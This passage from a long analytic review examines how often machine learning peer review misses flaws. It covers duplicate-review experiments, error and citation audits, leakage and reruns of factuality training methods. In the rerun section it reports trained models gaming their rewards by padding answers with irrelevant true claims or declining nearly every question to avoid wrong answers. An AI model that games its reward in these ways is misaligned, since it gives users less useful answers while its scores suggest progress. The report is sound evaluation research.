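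The clearest cases are the four papers that one committee accepted but the conference then rejected because of a fatal flaw. The chairs had given authors "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed" as an example of such a flaw. One of the four had been recommended as a spotlight, so a committee could strongly favor a paper and still miss a serious error. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference conditionally accepted both papers.

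Four cases among 401 acceptances is about 1%. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers that year, nearly all reviewed by only one committee. At the same rate, a second committee would have reported a fatal flaw in about 23 of the accepted papers. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 60 papers. The first committee may also have seen some of these flaws and thought them repairable. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out fatal flaws that the second committee would also have missed, and serious flaws that were not fatal.

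Neither experiment separated its results by subject, and papers on alignment methods for language models were much rarer when the experiments took place, before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Disagreements about alignment papers may more often be about taste, because reviewers can reasonably differ on whether a test measures honesty or how far a result generalizes. If so, a split decision on an alignment paper is weaker evidence of a missed error than one on a paper whose proof is either right or wrong.

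### What each reviewer noticed

Decisions are a crude measure of what reviewers notice, since a committee can reject a paper for its writing without seeing the overlap in its data. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the contents of the 2021 reviews to support the design of a checklist for reviewers. This comparison is also the most detailed evidence on how much two committees' reviews overlap.

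The sample consists of the 298 duplicated papers with public reviews, all of which NeurIPS accepted. These are the 99 papers that both committees accepted and the 203 on which they split, minus four with fatal flaws. So one committee wanted to reject about two thirds of these papers. The sample excludes the papers that both committees rejected, which probably had more serious flaws.

A language model divided the 2,319 reviews into claims that each made one point about the paper. It then grouped claims by different reviewers into one issue if they made the same point, even if one was more detailed than the other. For example, it matched a complaint about testing on only one dataset and one task with a suggestion to add other tasks.

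Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims had a match in the other committee's reviews, and 11.9% had an exact match. Of all the issues, 81% were each raised by only one reviewer. A typical paper had seven or eight reviewers across both committees. Each reviewer raised about five issues, and together they raised 27 distinct ones.

The small overlap suggests that many more issues remained unmentioned. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two committees each raise 12 issues, and 4 are the same. The second committee found 4 of the first committee's 12, which suggests that it finds about a third of all issues. If its own 12 are a third of the total, the total is 36. The committees raised 20 different issues between them, so an estimated 16 remain that neither raised. In general, with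 *n*₁ and *n*₂ issues and *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Liu and colleagues used a version of this method, called Chao2, that works with more than two reviewers. It relies on the number of issues that exactly one reviewer raised (*f*₁) and the number that exactly two raised (*f*₂). With *S* observed issues and *m* now standing for the number of reviewers, the estimated total is

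*S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)).

If eight reviewers raise 27 issues, of which 22 are each raised by only one reviewer and 3 by two, the formula estimates about 78 issues in total. If only 2 are raised by two reviewers, the estimate is 94, so the result for a single paper depends heavily on a few matches between reviewers. Across the 298 papers, the median estimate was about 90 issues.

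| Who reviews the paper | Share of the issues that its reviewers raised | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 6% |
| One committee of three or four | 57% | 18% |
| Both committees | 100% | 31% |

The 6% in this table is not a detection rate for serious flaws, because the issues include minor requests, such as a clearer explanation or one more experiment, and a reviewer who has noticed 15 things may write down only the five most important. The total of 90 could also be too high or too low. If the language model did not match two reviewers' comments that made the same point, the method counted them as separate issues and overestimated the total. Reviewers also tend to find the same easy issues, as with planted errors, which leads the method to underestimate the total. In the example with 36 issues, the 12 that a committee found might be mostly easy ones, and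 there might be many harder issues that neither committee had much chance of finding.

In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 of the 882 duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The simple formula gives 23 × 22/3, or about 169 papers. The chairs explained that reviewers were unsure what to flag, so this number is closer to how many papers some reviewer might flag than to how many had ethical problems. Liu and colleagues' total likewise includes wrong criticisms that reviewers would raise.

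To find out how many criticisms were wrong, Liu and colleagues had a language model compare reviewers' and area chairs' claims about 101 of the papers with the published versions. The model could call a claim refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence. Of the 5,527 claims concrete enough to check against the paper, the model judged 18.2% refuted, upheld 34.1%, and could not clearly decide the rest. One refuted claim was a reviewer's complaint that a paper did not mention a certain earlier study, which the published version discusses. When Liu and colleagues tested the model on 50 criticisms with known answers, it got 48 right.

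But the model used the final versions, which authors could revise after review. If a reviewer correctly pointed out a missing baseline and the authors then added it, the model would have counted the criticism as refuted. This could affect many cases, since 89% of refuted claims of all kinds involved an assumption that something was missing from the paper. The true share of false criticisms may be well below 18%. It could also be higher, because the model did not count uncertain cases as false.

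Claims that both committees made were no more likely to be upheld than claims that only one made, so an area chair can't assume that a lone criticism is less likely to be right. Yet only 5.7% of issues raised by one reviewer appeared in the area chair's explanation of the decision, compared with 27.1% of those raised by two reviewers and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Among issues from a single reviewer, those that the model upheld and those that it refuted both appeared about 5% of the time. The explanations averaged four claims, so an area chair may have considered an issue without mentioning it. Still, if most issues come from one reviewer, a correct report of a flaw can easily have no visible effect.

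Liu and colleagues give no separate results for baselines, train-test overlap or unsupported claims. Their appendix uses a complaint about a missing baseline as an example of a concrete claim, and 30.9% of concrete claims had a match in the other committee, compared with 40.4% of general judgements. The 30.9% figure may understate agreement about baselines, because the model had instructions to treat two different problems with baselines as separate issues. If one reviewer asks for a comparison with prompting and another for a comparison with an older training method, both have noticed inadequate comparisons, but the analysis may record no match.

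Broader categories don't solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues sorted the checkable claims into 50 general topics, a claim had a 22% chance of sharing its topic with something another reviewer of the same paper wrote. But the chance was 12% even for a reviewer of a different paper, because reviewers ask for more baselines on almost every paper. A request for more comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has noticed what is wrong with a particular comparison.

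### Submitting the paper again

A committee that finds a flaw and rejects the paper has not necessarily kept it out of the literature, because the authors can try another conference. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had turned down had a 14.9% chance with the other. If every later attempt had the same chance, the probability of at least one acceptance in three more tries would be

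1 − (1 − 0.149)³ = 0.38.

This overstates the chance for a typical rejected paper, mainly because 14.9% is an average over very different papers. Suppose a quarter of rejected papers are nearly good enough and have a 50% chance of acceptance each time, while the rest have a 3.2% chance. The average is still 14.9%, but only 29% of the papers get in within three tries, because the better ones get in early and those that remain have poor prospects.

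Many authors also give up after a rejection. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected and found that 71% never reappeared as preprints or in another indexed venue. ICLR later accepted 280 of the rejected papers. Authors rejected from NeurIPS 2014 were more persistent, or easier to trace. Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 427 (34%) in other venues, including 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS.

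New reviewers may also know about the earlier rejection, particularly if it came from ICLR, which publishes rejected papers with their reviews. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of authors and reviewers, cites evidence that knowing about a previous rejection makes reviewers more negative on average. Some authors also correct the flaw before resubmitting, in which case a later acceptance is a success for peer review.

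The 14.9% could also be too low, because it includes papers that authors withdrew. Without them it rises to 18%, which gives 45% after three tries. Authors can also try more than three times or choose a less selective venue. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) calls the general effect a "resubmission gap", in which a conference's real standard is lower than the one it sets because papers that fall short can be resubmitted until a committee overrates them. Authors whose paper has a hidden flaw therefore need only one committee that misses it.

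*Position* (2025), which argues that conferences should publish refutations, recounts that NeurIPS rejected an alignment paper by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and ICLR gave it a best paper award in 2025. The paper examines why the safety training of language models is easy to undo, and its senior author said that its key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions. Nothing in this account suggests that the paper had a serious flaw, and NeurIPS may have been wrong to reject it. But the same variation between committees can also get a flawed paper accepted.

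### Flaws that both committees miss

Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions need not be correct. For example, two committees that accepted papers based only on the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly without learning anything about the research. In a simulation of ICLR, Arbuzov and colleagues moved reviewers' scores closer together without giving the reviewers new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the quality of the accepted papers fell.

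For evaluation flaws, the more likely problem is that both committees miss the same flaw. In the invented sycophancy paper, 300 of the 1,000 test prompts were also in the training data. Neither committee would have had a reason to compare the files, so both might have accepted the paper, and the experiment would have recorded this as agreement. The same could happen with a poorly tuned baseline that a whole subfield uses. Acceptance by both committees therefore doesn't establish that any of the 99 papers they both accepted in 2021 is sound.

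The four fatal flaws give a rough idea of how many such papers there could be. If one committee finds a fatal flaw in a paper the other accepted with probability *q*, four discoveries imply about 4/*q* flawed acceptances among the 401. The BMJ experiment suggests a *q* of 74% for four reviewers, which gives about 5 acceptances, or 1%. The machine learning experiment suggests 5%, which gives 80, or 20%. Both detection rates come from planted errors and assume that reviewers miss errors independently, so the range only shows how much the answer depends on *q*. The true *q* is probably lower than a committee's average detection rate, because a flaw that one committee has missed is more likely to be hard to find.

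## Audits that count errors in accepted machine learning papers

The four fatal flaws in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment were discovered because a second committee read the papers. Most accepted papers never get a second review, but researchers can audit them for errors after publication. These audits cover far more papers than any experiment with reviewers, and they show which errors got through review.

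### Objective mistakes in 2,500 papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They looked only for objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table entry or a claim that contradicts the reported results.

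GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, read each paper and listed possible mistakes. It then rechecked the list and removed false alarms. It also marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. The process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

| Venue | Papers | Mistakes per paper | Change over time | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
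|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 (2018) to 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 (2021) to 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 (2022–23) to 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

The 2,500 papers averaged 4.66 mistakes each, and only 19 had none. About 27% had at least one potentially substantive mistake.

To find out how many of these mistakes were real, members of the team checked all 316 that the model had reported in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root from a correct formula. The team also planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, and the model found 60% of them. Together, these two figures suggest a true average of about

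4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper.

This is a rough estimate. The team chose the 60 papers from those with a potentially substantive mistake, so they were not typical, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one paper gave the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control contained an invalid step that undermined three of its four main theoretical results. People classified 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the model classified 76, but only 62 were in both groups. The standard for a substantive mistake was also lower than the one NeurIPS used for fatal flaws. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, and this counted as substantive because it could mislead readers. So the 27% is not an estimate of the share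 of papers that reviewers should have rejected.

It would also be unfair to blame reviewers for all of these mistakes. The invalid step in the control paper was in an appendix, which conferences don't require reviewers to read. Appendices may also explain some of the increase at NeurIPS, which only began to require them in the main PDF in 2024–25. But when Bianchi and colleagues limited the search to the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake still rose.

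The audit provides little evidence about missing baselines or train-test overlap, because the model had instructions not to comment on experimental design. The model could report an unsupported claim if it contradicted the paper's own numbers, but whether a conclusion generalizes too far has no clear right answer. The audit might have found no mistakes in the invented sycophancy paper, despite its missing comparison, its 300 overlapping prompts and its claim to make models honest.

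### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025

Other audits look for references to papers that don't exist, which language models often produce when authors ask them for citations. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the conference accepted. They work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used. The software searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and employees then checked by hand those it could not find. They listed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. One of the 53 papers, with two fabricated citations, is about making language models less toxic, which is an alignment topic.

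Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified the 100 fabricated citations. In 66, no detail matched a real publication, and another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with an invented title. Some should have been obvious, such as two references in one paper that gave the author as "Firstname Lastname" and another paper's citation of an article by John Smith and Jane Doe. But 49 of the 53 papers had only one or two fabricated citations among their genuine ones.

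These errors matter here because they are easy to check. A reviewer needs no expertise to search for a title, and the NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag such references (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). If several reviewers overlook a placeholder where an author's name should be, they probably haven't read the reference list closely and are unlikely to have looked up many of the cited papers. Looking up those papers is one way to discover that a baseline is out of date or that the authors have misdescribed it.

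It doesn't follow that they read the experiments carelessly. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them fabricated, and each of four reviewers looks up five at random. The chance that at least one reviewer comes across the fabricated one is

1 − (35/40)⁴ = 41%.

Even reviewers who check this carefully would therefore miss it more often than not, and most reviewers probably do less. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. They may reasonably prefer to spend the time on the method and results. The NeurIPS board pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may have asked a language model only to format a citation. Some false references may also have entered the papers after review, when authors prepared their final versions.

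Other audits found similar or higher rates. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from machine learning and computer security venues and found invalid citations in 1.07%. The rate rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–24 to 1.61% in 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a steeper rise at three language processing conferences, from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. They consider their numbers a lower bound because they checked by hand only the references their software failed to match.

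Software that checks citations can fail badly. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports a second audit of 50 survey papers about AI, after the software used in the first audit extracted no citations from 16 of them. The second audit found 13 fabricated references in four papers, and three of those papers were among the 16.

### Train-test overlap

Overlap affects results more directly than a false reference does. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys 22 reviews from 17 fields that use machine learning, such as medicine and political science, that together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

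Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Besides overlap between training and test data, these include inputs that give away the answer and test sets that do not represent the cases a claim is about.

| Type of leakage | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test the model on the data they trained it on |
| Joint pre-processing | They duplicate rare cases before splitting the data, so copies land on both sides |
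| Joint feature selection | They use the test data when choosing the model's inputs |
| Duplicates | The same item is in both the training and the test set |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs against it |
| Temporal leakage | A model that should predict the future trains on data from after the test period |
| Dependent samples | Images of the same patient are in both sets |
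| Biased test sample | Researchers leave borderline cases of autism out of the test |

The share of papers with leakage ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. These figures can't be averaged into a general rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan included only reviews that found leakage. They also excluded research that develops machine learning methods, which covers most papers on alignment methods. Their survey therefore shows that leakage often gets past reviewers in many fields, but not how often this happens at NeurIPS or ICML.

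Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses themselves in one field, civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models were no longer substantively better. The papers included the right baseline, but leakage made the comparison misleading. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught any of these errors just by reading the papers.

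*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Two people read each paper. They found that 24 papers (23.8%) did not even test their models on held-out data, and they couldn't tell whether another seven did. Only one paper had none of the nine problems they checked for, though some of these, such as a paywall, don't affect whether a result is right. The papers came from 74 journals and conferences, so the standard of review probably varied more than at the main machine learning conferences.

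### A leak that was visible in the paper

A paper's text sometimes shows signs that its training and test data overlap. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a 2021 paper on recognizing gestures from a drone, so that people in need of rescue could signal to it. The data came from videos of six people making ten gestures, with the frames converted into positions of the body's joints. The paper used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported an accuracy of 99.47% on the training data and 99.09% on the test data.

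Varga argues that they probably pooled all the frames and split them at random. This would inflate the score in several steps:

1. With about 8,900 samples, each person contributes around 148 per gesture on average. A random split puts about 133 of these in the training set and 15 in the test set, so the same six people are in both.
2. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If the samples are consecutive frames, a test frame has a 10% chance that the frame before it is also in the test set, and the same chance for the frame after it. Both are in the test set only 1% of the time, so 99% of test frames have a near copy in the training data.
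3. The model can therefore get a test frame right by matching it to its near copy. It can also rely on a person's proportions or way of moving, which would not help it with anyone else.
4. The test contains no strangers, so the score does not depend on how well the model recognizes their gestures. A model that would be right about strangers 70% of the time could score 99%, and so could one that would be right 95% of the time.

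A rescue drone will mostly meet strangers. The study could have measured how well the system works for them by training it on five people, testing it on the sixth, and repeating this until each person had been the test case once.

Varga gave the paper to six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all of them flagged the training and test data as not independent, citing the split by percentage, the small number of people and the tiny gap between training and test accuracy. But Varga asked specifically about leakage, told the models where to look, and did not test whether they would raise a false alarm on a sound paper (later experiments on AI reviewers address this problem). Varga also inferred the leakage from the paper and did not rerun the experiment. Still, the PDF contained enough information for a reviewer to ask how the authors had split the data.

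Alignment papers can have the same problem without any exact duplicates. If researchers generate prompts from templates and then split them at random, two prompts that differ only in a name can end up in the training and test sets. Preference data, which researchers use to train models on human judgements, can also overlap with test prompts.

### Statistical tests in benchmark papers

Unsupported claims are harder to count, because people disagree about how far a result generalizes. An audit can more easily check whether authors tested if a difference in results could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS or one of three language processing conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

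The invented sycophancy paper shows why this matters. On the 700 prompts without overlap, the rates were 29% for the trained model and 25% for the one-line instruction. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.29 × 0.71/700 + 0.25 × 0.75/700) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors on either side of the four-point difference, so it runs from just below zero to almost nine points, and the difference could be chance. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt might narrow the interval.

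A missing test doesn't make a claim false, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, cautions against treating all of the reported differences as noise. Some are far too large to be due to chance. But reviewers can see from the PDF whether a paper reports uncertainty, so those who accepted the 84% of papers that did not either missed the omission or didn't consider such reporting necessary.

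Bean and colleagues also examined construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence for it. Of those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Benchmarks for alignment made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers, and were often meant to measure disputed concepts such as harmlessness. When a method paper uses one of these benchmarks to claim that a model has become less harmful, the claim is open to the same dispute. The percentages are imprecise, since the 29 experts who read the papers reached only moderate agreement on the 46 that two of them coded.

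### Why audits give no detection rate

If reviewers report a flaw in *c* of the submissions that have it and miss it in *m*, their detection rate is *c*/(*c* + *m*). An audit of accepted papers finds only some of the misses, since it excludes papers that reviewers rejected for other reasons. It also leaves out almost all of *c*, because papers in which reviewers caught the flaw were often rejected or corrected.

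The same audit result can therefore fit very different standards of review. Suppose a share *s* of submissions have a fabricated citation, and a share *f* of accepted papers do. The chance of acceptance for an affected paper, relative to an unaffected one, is then

*f*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *f*)).

At NeurIPS 2025, *f* was about 1.1%, but *s* is unknown.

| Share of submissions affected (assumed) | Chance of acceptance relative to an unaffected paper |
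|---|---|
| 1.1% | 100% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% |

Review makes no difference in the first row and removes most of the affected papers in the last. Even in the last row, reviewers might have rejected those papers without noticing any false references, because authors who don't check their citations may also write weaker papers.

Checks for fabricated citations at two conferences give partial evidence of how often reviewers catch errors. GPTZero scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR 2026 and found fabricated citations in 50. Most of the reviewers of those papers had missed them. In a check separate from ordinary reviewing, ICLR (2026) later scanned all submissions with software, had at least three people look at each flagged paper, and rejected those with confirmed fabrications. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) reported that reviewers for its 2026 conference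 had identified "many" non-existent references, which led to rejections. A final check then found more in over 100 papers it had already accepted. ACL did not publish how many papers the reviewers caught. If they caught 100, that would be about half of the known cases, and if they caught 20, about a sixth.

To measure how often reviewers catch flaws in real papers, researchers would have to look for flaws in all submissions, including rejected ones, and then check which flaws the reviewers reported. They could do this for missing baselines and unsupported claims using ICLR's public archive of rejected papers and reviews. Train-test overlap would be harder to check, because they would often need the authors' data and code. In the audit by Destefanis and colleagues, 67 of the 101 papers identified their data clearly enough to find it, and only 19 linked to their code.

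## What happens when published alignment methods are run again

Establishing whether a method works requires training a model with it and measuring the result, not just auditing the paper's text. Researchers have done this for several peer-reviewed alignment methods, and many of the published gains shrank or disappeared. There are few such reruns, and some had much smaller budgets than the original work, so they are better evidence of which flaws get past reviewers than of how often flaws do.

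### Five factuality methods in their original set-ups

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reran five methods for training language models to make fewer false statements, all from papers that had passed peer review. NeurIPS accepted *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) for its main track, and *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language processing conference. Findings volumes contain papers that a conference accepts but leaves out of its main proceedings. In 2026, ACL published KnowRL in its main proceedings and FAITH in its Findings, and ICML published a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

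| Method | How it trains the model |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual questions, then on pairs of answers in which the more accurate one counts as better |
| FactAlign | Labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and trains the model to produce more of the good ones |
| KnowRL | Gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus points for format and some credit for true statements in the reasoning behind a wrong answer |
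| FactGRPO | Rewards long answers for claims that outside evidence supports |
| FAITH | Estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes the estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on it |

Researchers score a long answer with software that splits it into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its precision is *S*/*T*.

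Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each paper's own experiment. They used the original code, data and trained models where they could get them, and recorded every change they had to make. FLAME had no public code, so they rebuilt the method and retrained a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on biographies, compared with ordinary preference training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
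| FLAME | How often a judge prefers its answers to those of the ordinarily trained model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Combined precision and recall after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test with short questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on other factual prompts | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
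| FAITH | Average precision gain on four datasets, without its retrieval stage | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

None of the five papers reproduced in full. Of 14 comparisons with published results, five reproduced, two went in the same direction by a different amount, and seven failed. But four of the seven failures concern FactGRPO, which Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, so those four are weak evidence about the method. A fifth failure came when they retrained FactAlign without a general-purpose part of its training data. Huang and Chen had already reported that the gain disappears without that part. Huang and Chen's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points in the rerun.

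FLAME's failure is harder to dismiss. Lin and colleagues had claimed that their method makes a model more factual without making it less helpful. A preference rate near 50% would support the helpfulness claim, but at 37.7%, the judge usually preferred the ordinarily trained model. The factuality gain was also half the size reported originally, and most of it came from a drop in the comparison model. Ordinary preference training lowered precision from 53.9 to 51.6, while FLAME ended at 54.2, only 0.3 points above a model with no preference training. In the original paper, that difference was 3.2 points. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired judge, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

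KnowRL is an example of a paper whose result can be reproduced but does not support its claim. Its reported accuracy on SimpleQA excludes every question the model declines to answer. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 SimpleQA questions to the base model and to the trained model that KnowRL released.

| | Base model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Answered | 449 | 35 |
| Answered correctly | 9 | 2 |
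| Accuracy on answered questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Accuracy on the questions answered nearly tripled, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from 440 to 33, which is a benefit if false statements are the main concern. However, a model could avoid false statements entirely by declining every question, so fewer wrong answers don't show that the model knows more.

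The points for answers help explain this behavior. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns on average

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

while declining earns 1. By this part of the reward alone, answering pays only if *p* is above two thirds. KnowRL uses a first stage of ordinary fine-tuning to keep training stable, and with that stage and the paper's settings, the rerun model declined only 0.2% of training questions. Without the first stage, or with the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the one in the paper, the model ended up declining at least 97% of them.

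### The same methods on one model

The published figures don't show which of the five methods is best, because the papers share no base model or test set. In a second experiment, Amatya and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and compared the results on two tests made up of short questions and two that ask for long answers.

A model could get high precision by making one safe claim and stopping, so the score for long answers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the target number, set at 20 for biographies and 19 for other prompts. The F1 scores below count only claims that are relevant to the prompt.

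| Model | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Biographies, F1 | Other long answers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (none of the methods) | 3.4% | 41.6% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. FactGRPO got 52 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions right, compared with 34 for the untrained model, but it attempted 586 instead of 188, so wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. Its F1 gain of 0.017 on biographies was statistically significant, but not when *K* was changed to 23.

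FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers were so short. They averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, compared with 274 words for the untrained model.

A difference that isn't significant may still be real. With 817 TruthfulQA questions, the margin of error on a difference between two models is at most about five percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss a true gain of two or three points, though it would be unlikely to miss a gain of ten.

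This experiment also differs from a reproduction, because four of the five papers used other base models. A method that worked on an older model may add nothing to a newer one that its developers have already trained extensively. The result on the newer model matters more to a reader deciding whether to use the method today, but the original set-up matters more for judging the reviewers, since that is what they reviewed.

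The second stage of training, which uses preferences or rewards, contributed very little. For the four methods with a first stage of their own, Amatya and colleagues also tested the model after that stage alone. Its accuracy on short questions was within 0.7 percentage points of the fully trained model's. A table that compares only the untrained and fully trained models does not show this, so the first stage alone is a useful baseline for a reviewer to request.

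### What the rewards encouraged

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favored length, format or brevity over factuality. FactGRPO's reward is the clearest case. Its main term is

*S*/(1 + *T*),

which does not depend on whether a claim answers the question. Suppose an answer makes eight claims and the evidence supports four. The term is 4/9, or 0.44. If the model adds ten true statements about something else, it rises to 14/19, or 0.74. A separate term for relevance adds at most 0.1.

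In one run, a prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The main term gave this answer a score of 0.93. The relevance term was left out of that run by mistake, but a second run with it produced much the same behavior.

It is less clear that training made the habit worse. Irrelevant but true claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers. The reward failed to discourage such claims, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them. FAITH's brevity can be traced more clearly to its first stage, which trains the model on the short reference answers of quiz datasets. Biographies had already shrunk to three words by the end of that stage.

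The scores also depended heavily on how Amatya and colleagues measured factuality. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand and agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, the software matched them 84% of the time. A gain of a few points under one judge and one source of evidence is therefore weak support for a claim about factuality in general.

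Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers limit alignment claims to the level at which they collected evidence: the model, its responses, its interactions with users, or its deployment. These factuality scores all measure responses to fixed prompts, so even a perfect reproduction would not show whether people who use the model end up with fewer false beliefs.

### Limits of the reproduction

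Most of the compromises in the rerun may make the methods look worse than they are. In the comparison on one model, Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, whereas FactGRPO's developers had trained the whole model on 40 high-end processors. Like a poorly tuned baseline, a briefly trained copy of someone else's method can perform worse than the method would if trained properly.

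Each method also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. FLAME is supposed to use training answers from the model being trained, but the comparison on one model reused answers from an older 70-billion-parameter model. Amatya and colleagues asked all five research teams about discrepancies between papers and code, and only the FAITH team had replied by the time the study was written up. The study is a preprint, so unlike the five papers, it has not passed peer review.

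The findings that don't depend on retraining are the most secure. KnowRL released the model that produced the refusals, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the rewards. The conclusion that none of the methods helps Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is less secure, because longer training might change it.

### Simple and well-tuned baselines

Other reruns are more directly relevant to missing baselines. Many alignment methods learn from preferences, which are pairs of answers where a person or a judge model has marked the better one. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and researchers must choose which pairs to have labelled. At ICML in 2024, Muldrew and colleagues presented a method for active selection, which means picking the pairs that seem most informative.

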